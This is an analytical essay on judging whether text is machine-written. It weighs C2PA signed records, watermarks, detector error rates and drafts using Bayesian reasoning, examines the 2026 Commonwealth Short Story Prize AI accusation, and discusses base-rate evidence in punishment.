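Suppose a student gets an essay from a chatbot and types it into a new document in a text editor that signs its files. The editor signs a record that it created the document, along with a hash and a time stamp. The record is valid and every assertion in it is true, but none of them covers who composed the essay, so a teacher would be wrong to take the record as proof that the student did.

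The student might add a statement that no AI was used. C2PA lets software mark an assertion as entered by a person, so a careful reader could see that the editor hadn't established it, but someone who sees only a "verified" badge would not know this.

More secure hardware wouldn't close this gap. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends secure hardware in cameras and recorders to make their records trustworthy. Such a camera can show that an image came from its sensor, but an equally secure keyboard could show only that someone pressed the keys, not whether they composed the sentences or copied them from a second screen. Editing software that kept every draft would make the deception more work, but an ordinary signature doesn't provide that process evidence.

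The value of the record therefore depends on how many dishonest writers retype machine-written text. Suppose half of all essays are machine-written and 80% of honest students hand in a signed essay. If 10% of the dishonest students retype theirs and get a signature, a signed essay has an 89% chance of being human-written. If 60% of them do, the chance falls to 57%.

### Can signed records replace detectors?

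Signed records can confirm that a text came from a publisher that signs its work, whereas detectors can't identify a publisher. A web browser already confirms which site a page came from, so a signed record is most useful after the text has been copied elsewhere, but web articles tend to lose their records at that point. Signed PDFs would protect a company's announcements better, because people usually forward the whole file, including the record.

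Signed records can also identify machine-written text if its maker discloses the origin and the record stays attached. If a chatbot exports a report with a label marking it as model-generated, software can read the label instead of guessing from the style. TikTok already uses C2PA records to label AI-generated uploads. If the user copies the report's text into an email, the label will probably be lost. A watermark in the wording would survive copying, so the two methods complement each other.

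Disclosure labels can be used against honest writers. Someone could paste a student's essay into a chatbot, ask for it back unchanged as a signed PDF, and get a record that lists the model as the essay's source. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks that similarly make authentic images, audio or video look synthetic. As with a forged watermark, the student's best defense would be a dated copy of the original.

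Readers can't use signed records to catch someone who conceals their use of AI. IPTC states that C2PA can't identify AI-generated content that carries no credentials. A person who wants to hide the source can delete the record, retype the text or use an open-weight model that never adds one. Suppose that half of 1,000 texts are machine-written and that 200 of those are labeled as such. A reader can set the 200 aside, but 300 of the remaining 800, or about 38%, are still machine-written. The reader needs a detector or some other evidence to find them.

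### If every honest writer signed

Supporters of signing reply that if all honest writers sign their work, unsigned work will be suspect, and nobody will need to detect concealed AI use directly. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Svilich argues more narrowly that if readers expect a signature from a trusted source and don't find one, they know that someone has tampered with the text.

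Publishers may have a reason to sign their content. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 people previews of news articles with images, some with provenance labels. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. But the experiment tested labels on images, so it is only indirect evidence that readers would value signed text.

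If readers treat the lack of a signed record as evidence of machine writing, the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that lack one. The next table uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are machine-written. The last two columns give the share of unsigned texts that are machine-written, first if no machine-written texts are signed and then if people retype and sign half of them.

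| Honest texts that arrive signed | Honest texts that look suspect | Machine share, no retyping | Machine share, half retyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 18% | 10% |
| 90% | 900 | 53% | 36% |
| 99% | 90 | 92% | 85% |

In the top row with retyping, the machine share of unsigned texts is the same 10% as among all texts, so a missing record is no evidence that a machine wrote the text. Flagging unsigned texts would match a detector's 1% false-positive rate only if 99% of honest texts arrived signed. Even if every honest writer signed, losing one record in five through copying or clean-up would leave 20% of honest texts looking suspect.

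Cost and paperwork would keep some honest people from signing. According to IPTC, a certificate for a publisher's identity costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and fitting signing into a newsroom's systems usually costs more. An individual could use a product that signs for them, but its developer would first have to join C2PA's conformance program. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide technical documentation, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers who maintain a free text editor may not want to, and then everyone who writes in that editor would look suspect.

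C2PA froze its interim trust list on January 1, 2026. The list takes no new entries, and the certificates already on it will eventually expire. Work signed while those certificates were valid will still pass under the older rules.

The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted by IPTC, says that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. An anonymous source can still prove their identity privately to a newspaper, which then signs in public. To protect such sources, IPTC recommends that publishers strip all earlier records and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This is sensible, but it also removes the history of how the text was made. The approach doesn't help people who post anonymously without a publisher. Their software could sign the text without naming them, but the signature would show little more than which program they used.

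Perhaps the best argument against treating unsigned work as suspect is that almost nothing written before ChatGPT has a signed record of origin, though it is the writing most likely to be human. Readers who distrusted unsigned work would doubt an essay from 1995 but accept a chatbot essay that someone retyped and signed yesterday. An archive can use C2PA to add a record to an old work, but a signature from 2026 proves only what the archive asserted in 2026.

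IPTC decides who joins its list of verified news publishers, so an independent blogger who isn't a news publisher can't get that endorsement. Young and colleagues want research and public education to help stop people from discrediting legitimate media that lacks provenance. They work for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, so this worry isn't limited to the standard's opponents.

The argument works in a small, controlled setting. If a central bank issued every statement as a signed PDF and told the public so, an unsigned PDF claiming to come from the bank would deserve suspicion. Svilich's conclusion that someone must have tampered with an unsigned document is still too strong for ordinary text, because copying a paragraph removes the signature.

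### Who signs text now

Almost all the C2PA adoption on public record in 2026 is for images and video. IPTC's July list of public users includes France Télévisions, which signs its daily news broadcasts, as well as camera makers, phone makers and Adobe's editing software. IPTC notes that the standard now supports text, but it lists no publisher that signs the text of its articles. IPTC itself signs the images on its blog posts.

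Readers would also need to get into the habit of checking Content Credentials. Most places don't show them by default, so people usually need a browser extension or a separate validator to see them. LinkedIn shows a small icon on signed images but strips the record from the copy it displays, so a reader can't check that copy independently.

Tools for signing text already exist. Encypher's commercial service is on IPTC's list of products that meet C2PA's requirements, and programmers can use free libraries. A developer's March 2026 proposal, erik-sv (2026), *Content Provenance experiment (C2PA 2.3 §A.7 text authentication)*, would add text signing to WordPress's AI plugin. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites, so this could make signing much more common, but the proposal was still waiting for approval after at least one round of revisions.

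OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach Content Credentials to generated content, according to IPTC, which doesn't say that this includes text. Young and colleagues wrote in January that C2PA could cover text only in formats such as Office documents and PDFs. The EU's code gives its signatories a reason to sign such files, but that doesn't show that they all do.

No major newspaper is publicly known to routinely sign its article text, no large chatbot to attach Content Credentials to its plain-text answers, and no popular word processor to sign everything people write. Smaller trials may exist. For now, a missing record is almost no evidence of machine writing. Even if one in a thousand human-written texts had a record and no machine-written text did, a missing record would multiply the odds of machine writing by only about 1.001.

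## Deciding about one text from several kinds of evidence

A teacher or editor with one disputed text may have to weigh a detector's flag, the absence of a watermark or signature, a folder of drafts and the writer's denial. The odds form of Bayes' rule can combine these, because the odds after one piece of evidence become the starting odds for the next. If the pieces are independent among human texts and among machine texts, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together.

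### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each have 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 90. If their errors are independent, two flags together have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100. At a base rate of 1%, one flag raises the probability that the text is machine-written to 48%, and two raise it to 99%.

If the detectors' errors are not independent, the second flag's ratio must be calculated from texts that the first detector has already flagged. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the machine texts that the first one caught, but also half of the human texts that the first one wrongly flagged. The second flag's ratio is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the two flags together raise the probability only to 63%. A second detector that always repeated the first one's verdict would not change the probability.

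In 2023, seven detectors all flagged the same 18 human-written essays, and Schnell traces these shared errors to the essays' low perplexity. Pangram and Binoculars, which work differently from each other, made nearly independent errors on old web pages. A second detector is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first.

Contradictory results can still favor one conclusion. If the errors are independent, one flag and one clean result have a combined likelihood ratio of about 9, which favors machine authorship. A second clean result lowers the ratio to about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

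An accuser who tries five such detectors and reports only the one that flagged the text has much weaker evidence than it seems. About 4.9% of human texts would be flagged by at least one of the five, so the ratio is about 20, not 90. A panel should ask for the results from every detector the accuser tried.

### What a missing mark proves

Suppose 70% of machine-written texts come from models that add a watermark or signed record, and half of those marks survive until someone checks. Then 35% of machine-written texts still have a mark, which leaves 65% without one. If human texts never have a mark, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 for machine over human authorship.

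| Out of 1,000 texts | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts with a mark | 175 | 315 |
| Machine texts without a mark | 325 | 585 |
| Human texts, all without a mark | 500 | 100 |
| Machine share of unmarked texts | 39% | 85% |

A missing mark therefore lowers the probability of machine authorship from 50% to 39%, or from 90% to 85%. If every company marked its text but half of the marks still disappeared, the 85% would fall only to 82%. Even if 95% of machine texts started with a mark and 90% of those marks survived, an unmarked text would have a 57% chance of being machine-written at the 90% base rate.

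The survival rate is an average over careless and careful users. Someone who expects a check can paraphrase the text, which tends to both remove the watermark and get past the detector. A missing mark therefore adds little to a clean result. At a base rate of 90%, a clean result from one of the detectors above lowers the probability of machine authorship to 48%. If the missing mark were independent of the detector's result, it would lower the probability to 37%. But if only a tenth of the machine texts that the detector missed still have their marks, the probability falls only to 45%.

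### Asking the writer

Schnell compares detection with Alan Turing's imitation game, a 1950 thought experiment in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden respondents and tries to identify the machine. The interrogator can get more evidence by following up a surprising answer or returning to an earlier one, but a detector has only the finished essay.

Schnell puts this in terms of total variation distance (TV). If a text is equally likely to be human or machine-written before the test, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

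½ × (1 − TV)

With a TV of 0.4, the best possible detector is wrong 30% of the time. An interrogator can do better by choosing questions that the two kinds of respondent would answer differently. If their answers had a TV of 0.9, the lowest possible error rate would be 5%. Basing each question on the previous answers can't make the best possible interview worse, because the interrogator could still use a fixed list.

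A teacher who questions a student about an essay has to work out whether the student wrote it or only studied what a chatbot wrote. This can be hard, because a student who studied the essay carefully can answer almost as well as one who wrote it. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose a particular example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument would still hold under a new assumption.

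Other process evidence comes from records that the writer kept while working. Each kind has weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could fake it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | When and how the wording changed | Retype machine text in stages and edit it along the way | Exposes abandoned ideas, comments and working hours |
| Notes | Reading and planning behind the text | Have a chatbot write notes afterward and change the file dates | Can expose private reading or confidential sources |
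| Typing log | Every keystroke, pause and deletion | Copy from a second screen with deliberate pauses, or use a program that does this | Amounts to close surveillance and can reveal a disability |
| Supervised writing | What the person can write under known conditions | Use a hidden device or memorize a machine text | Requires observation, sometimes by webcam at home |
| Oral questioning | Whether the person understands the text and can explain its choices | Study the text beforehand, or read out a chatbot's answers in a remote interview | Low if nobody records it, though the person may have to discuss their health |

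Version histories, notes and typing logs are evidence of how the text was written, whereas supervised writing and oral questioning are mostly evidence of what the person can do now. Schnell warns that performance also depends on time pressure, verbal fluency and familiarity with the format, so a nervous student may do badly when questioned about an essay they wrote themselves.

Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at a medical school in Texas, found that some trainee doctors presented their case reports less well than they had written them. The article suggests that someone who can defend a work articulately probably wrote it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but someone who defends a work poorly may still have written it, since many good writers speak badly.

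Process evidence can change a decision. Suppose a quarter of the essays in a class are machine-written and a detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 flags one of them. The probability that a machine wrote it is 97%. The student then produces drafts in which the sentences change gradually. If 80% of honest students and 5% of dishonest ones could do this, the probability falls to 65%. The student also explains the essay well. If 90% of honest students and 30% of dishonest ones could do this, the probability falls further, to 38%.

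But a student who forged drafts would probably prepare for the interview too. If 80% of forgers do well in it, a good interview lowers the probability only from 65% to 63%. As with detectors, two pieces of evidence with the same weakness shouldn't be treated as independent.

Missing drafts are weak evidence of cheating. If half of honest students save no drafts and 95% of dishonest students can't produce convincing ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.9. A university can strengthen this evidence by telling students in advance to keep their drafts. To protect privacy, students can store the drafts themselves and hand them over only if there is a dispute.

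### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter, and its judges read unpublished stories without knowing who wrote them. On May 13, 2026, the Commonwealth Foundation announced five regional winners from 7,806 entries, and the literary magazine *Granta* published their stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the story is about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife.

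Within days, readers on social media were calling the story AI-generated, citing its dashes, its metaphors and its many "not this, but that" sentences. On May 18, one of them ran it through Pangram, which scored it 100% AI-generated. Pangram's figures for the prize stories are the share of a text's segments that the software classifies as AI (Pangram, 2026), so the score means that it flagged every segment, not that the story was certain to be machine-written.

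The company then checked the regional winners back to 2012. It flagged three of the five from 2026 and one from 2025. According to Scroll.in, a Pangram researcher said that no earlier winner appeared to be AI-written. If there were five winners a year, about 65 earlier stories went unflagged, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 4.5%. Even at that rate, if its errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag three or more stories in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of five.

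Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 2026 flags, but Pangram's conclusion still rests on three assumptions. The first is that the older stories are a fair test, which they may not be if some were in the detector's training data. The second is that human literary style has not moved much toward that of chatbots since those stories were written. The third is that Nazir's way of working, which included dictating to a phone, does not produce text that the detector misclassifies as machine-written.

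*Granta* asked Claude, a chatbot, about the story. Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, reported Claude's answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few oddly specific passages might be a person's work. O'Sullivan (2026) calls this an internal review in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, but Rausing's statement mentions no other test. Treating the answer as evidence assumes that Claude rarely gives the same answer about human fiction, and *Granta* published no error rate. Claude may also have responded to the same features of the text as Pangram, in which case the two results together are little stronger evidence than one alone.

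Rausing wrote that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", that "perhaps we never will know", and that the AI-generated criticism might itself be biased. *Granta* kept the stories online. Its board later decided to end publishing partnerships that give the magazine no editorial control, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*.

Razmi Farook, the Foundation's director-general, at first relied on the writers' word. In May, Farook (2026) said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. She added that putting unpublished fiction into a detector would raise problems of consent and ownership. This is a good reason not to screen entries without permission, but it is weaker for the five winning stories, which were already online.

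The Foundation then conducted a month-long review, interviewing all five regional winners about how they had worked and examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On June 22, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later, Nazir won the overall prize.

Nazir has consistently denied using AI. He says he wrote six or seven drafts and used speech-to-text software because of health problems. According to the *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, he could see only three or four lines on his phone at a time, so he perfected each line before moving on. Working this way could explain a highly polished style. Dictation would also make a typing log hard to interpret, because dictated text can appear in bursts,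 like pasted text.

The Foundation's conclusion assumes that the files date from when the writers were working and that they show people composing the stories. But someone could dictate or retype a chatbot's sentences and save the result in stages. The drafts may rule this out, but the Foundation hasn't described how the wording changed from one draft to the next, and it mentions no outside examiner in its statement. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the Caine Prize relied on similar evidence (interviews and draft metadata) when it upheld its own award.

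Farook also argued that writers who don't fit a "metropolitan" norm are the first to be suspected. Pangram's clean results on earlier winners are some evidence that the software doesn't simply mistake Commonwealth fiction for machine text. But they don't show whether readers, who chose which stories to accuse, were quicker to suspect these writers.

Two people could reason the same way and still disagree about a case like this. Suppose 10% of the stories that win a prize are machine-written, and a detector that catches 90% of machine-written stories flags one winner. The organizers then review its drafts and clear it, using a review that clears 95% of honest writers. The next table shows the probability that a machine wrote the story, under different assumptions about how often the detector and the review are wrong.

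| | Review clears 30% of machine-written stories | Review clears 2% of machine-written stories |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human stories | 41% | 4% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human stories | 97% | 68% |

Nobody knows the right figures for Nazir's story, so the table can't show who wrote it. Pangram's defenders in effect assume a figure near the table's lower left, while the Foundation assumes one near the upper right. With the writer's consent, an outside examiner could narrow this disagreement by describing what the drafts show.

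The Foundation could routinely ask the 25 shortlisted writers for drafts and dated records, so that a request would not be an accusation. O'Sullivan thinks it unrealistic for prizes to demand this evidence, given the number of entries, but the Foundation didn't need it from all 7,806 entrants. Clearer rules would also help. Ilo (2026), in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, points out that the entry rules required original work but had no clause on AI. The Foundation has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026).

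### Condemning someone on a base rate

If 90 of the 100 essays in a class are machine-written, each essay has a 90% chance of being machine-written before anyone reads it. A panel that treated a 90% probability as enough to punish a student could punish all 100 students without running a test, including the ten who wrote their own essays.

Legal philosophers have argued about this kind of case for decades. In his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*, L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The chance that any one spectator was a gatecrasher is 50.1%, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". The organizers could sue every spectator and win, even against the 499 who had paid. Most people find this unacceptable. Requiring a higher probability doesn't remove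 the problem, because if 999 spectators were gatecrashers, the one who had paid could still lose.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that base rates lack a causal connection to the individual case. In her example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six in ten of the taxis in town belong to one company. That share has no causal connection to which taxi caused the accident. A witness's report that the taxi was red does have one, because the taxi's color would help cause the report. By this test, a watermark match is good evidence about a text, since the secret key normally causes the pattern. A detector's flag also depends on the text, but if a student has always written like a chatbot, that style could have caused the flag.

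In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test, which is whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. (They call this "sensitivity", but it differs from a detector's sensitivity.) The proportion of gatecrashers fails this test because it would have been almost the same if one of them had paid. The three also argued that the test matters in practice. One person's honesty hardly changes a base rate, so punishing people because of it gives nobody a reason to obey the rule. In the class of 100, an honest student would face the same punishment as a dishonest one and might as well use the chatbot.

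There are also serious arguments for considering base rates when judging a single text. All evidence is statistical to some extent, including a witness's reliability and a detector's false-positive rate, which comes from other people's texts. Ignoring base rates also leads to more mistakes and can hurt innocent people. When only 1% of essays are machine-written, a flag from an otherwise good detector may well be wrong, and a panel needs the base rate to see this. A panel that refused to consider it would punish many more honest students.

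It's often unclear which base rate to use. A student belongs to a course, a year group and a language group, and each may have a different rate of AI use. If the panel used a higher rate for international students, an honest international student could lose a case on evidence that wouldn't convict a classmate. The estimate can also become circular if a university treats its own convictions as confirmed cases and estimates the base rate from them, because earlier estimates may have contributed to those convictions.

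One reasonable compromise is for a panel to use the real base rate when it is below 50% and start from even odds when it is higher, so that a low rate protects the accused but a high one does not add to the case against them. To be 95% sure, the panel would then always need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 19. At a base rate of 90%, the ordinary calculation would require only 2.1, which even a very poor detector can provide. The compromise would let more dishonest students go unpunished, but it treats high and low rates differently because a false accusation does more harm than an undetected machine-written essay.

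### What each kind of decision needs

These objections apply to blaming a person. Many uses of detectors don't involve blame, and they can rely on weaker evidence.

| Decision | What it has to establish | Can a high base rate count against a text? | Evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam | The message is probably unwanted | Yes | A score, plus a way to recover mistakes |
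| Sampling for research | The share of machine text in a group | The base rate is what the researcher wants to find | Flags, plus error rates from similar texts |
| Grading | What the student knows and can do | No | Supervised work, or questions about the essay |
| Punishment | This person broke a known rule | No | Strong evidence of what this person did, after they have had a chance to answer it |

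A spam filter can use a threshold that weighs the harm of false positives against that of misses, because wrongly filtering a message usually does little damage and the recipient can retrieve it. A magazine could similarly send flagged stories to a second reader. It should be more careful if it rejects them unread, and even more careful if it bans their authors.

Researchers don't need to know which flags are right, as long as they know the detector's error rates. Someone who later uses one flag from the same study to accuse a writer needs much stronger evidence than the researchers did.

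Grading is harder, because a lower mark for suspected AI use is a punishment even if the teacher doesn't call it one. Global Voices recounts a secondhand story about a student in Trinidad whose school sets a maximum AI score for coursework. Her best work scores above that limit, so she adds errors on purpose and loses marks for them. A teacher who wants to know what she has learned would do better to question her about the essay or have her write part of it in class.

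Questioning 100 students for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. A teacher could instead question a random fifth of the students on each assignment. A student who handed in ten chatbot essays would then have an 89% chance of being questioned at least once, and being chosen would not imply suspicion.

Punishment requires evidence that the student broke the rules. A detector flag can be a reason to ask for drafts and an explanation, but the panel should judge these on their merits rather than treat them as attempts to overturn a verdict. If the case fails and a detector later flags the student again, the university should not count the old flag as extra evidence.
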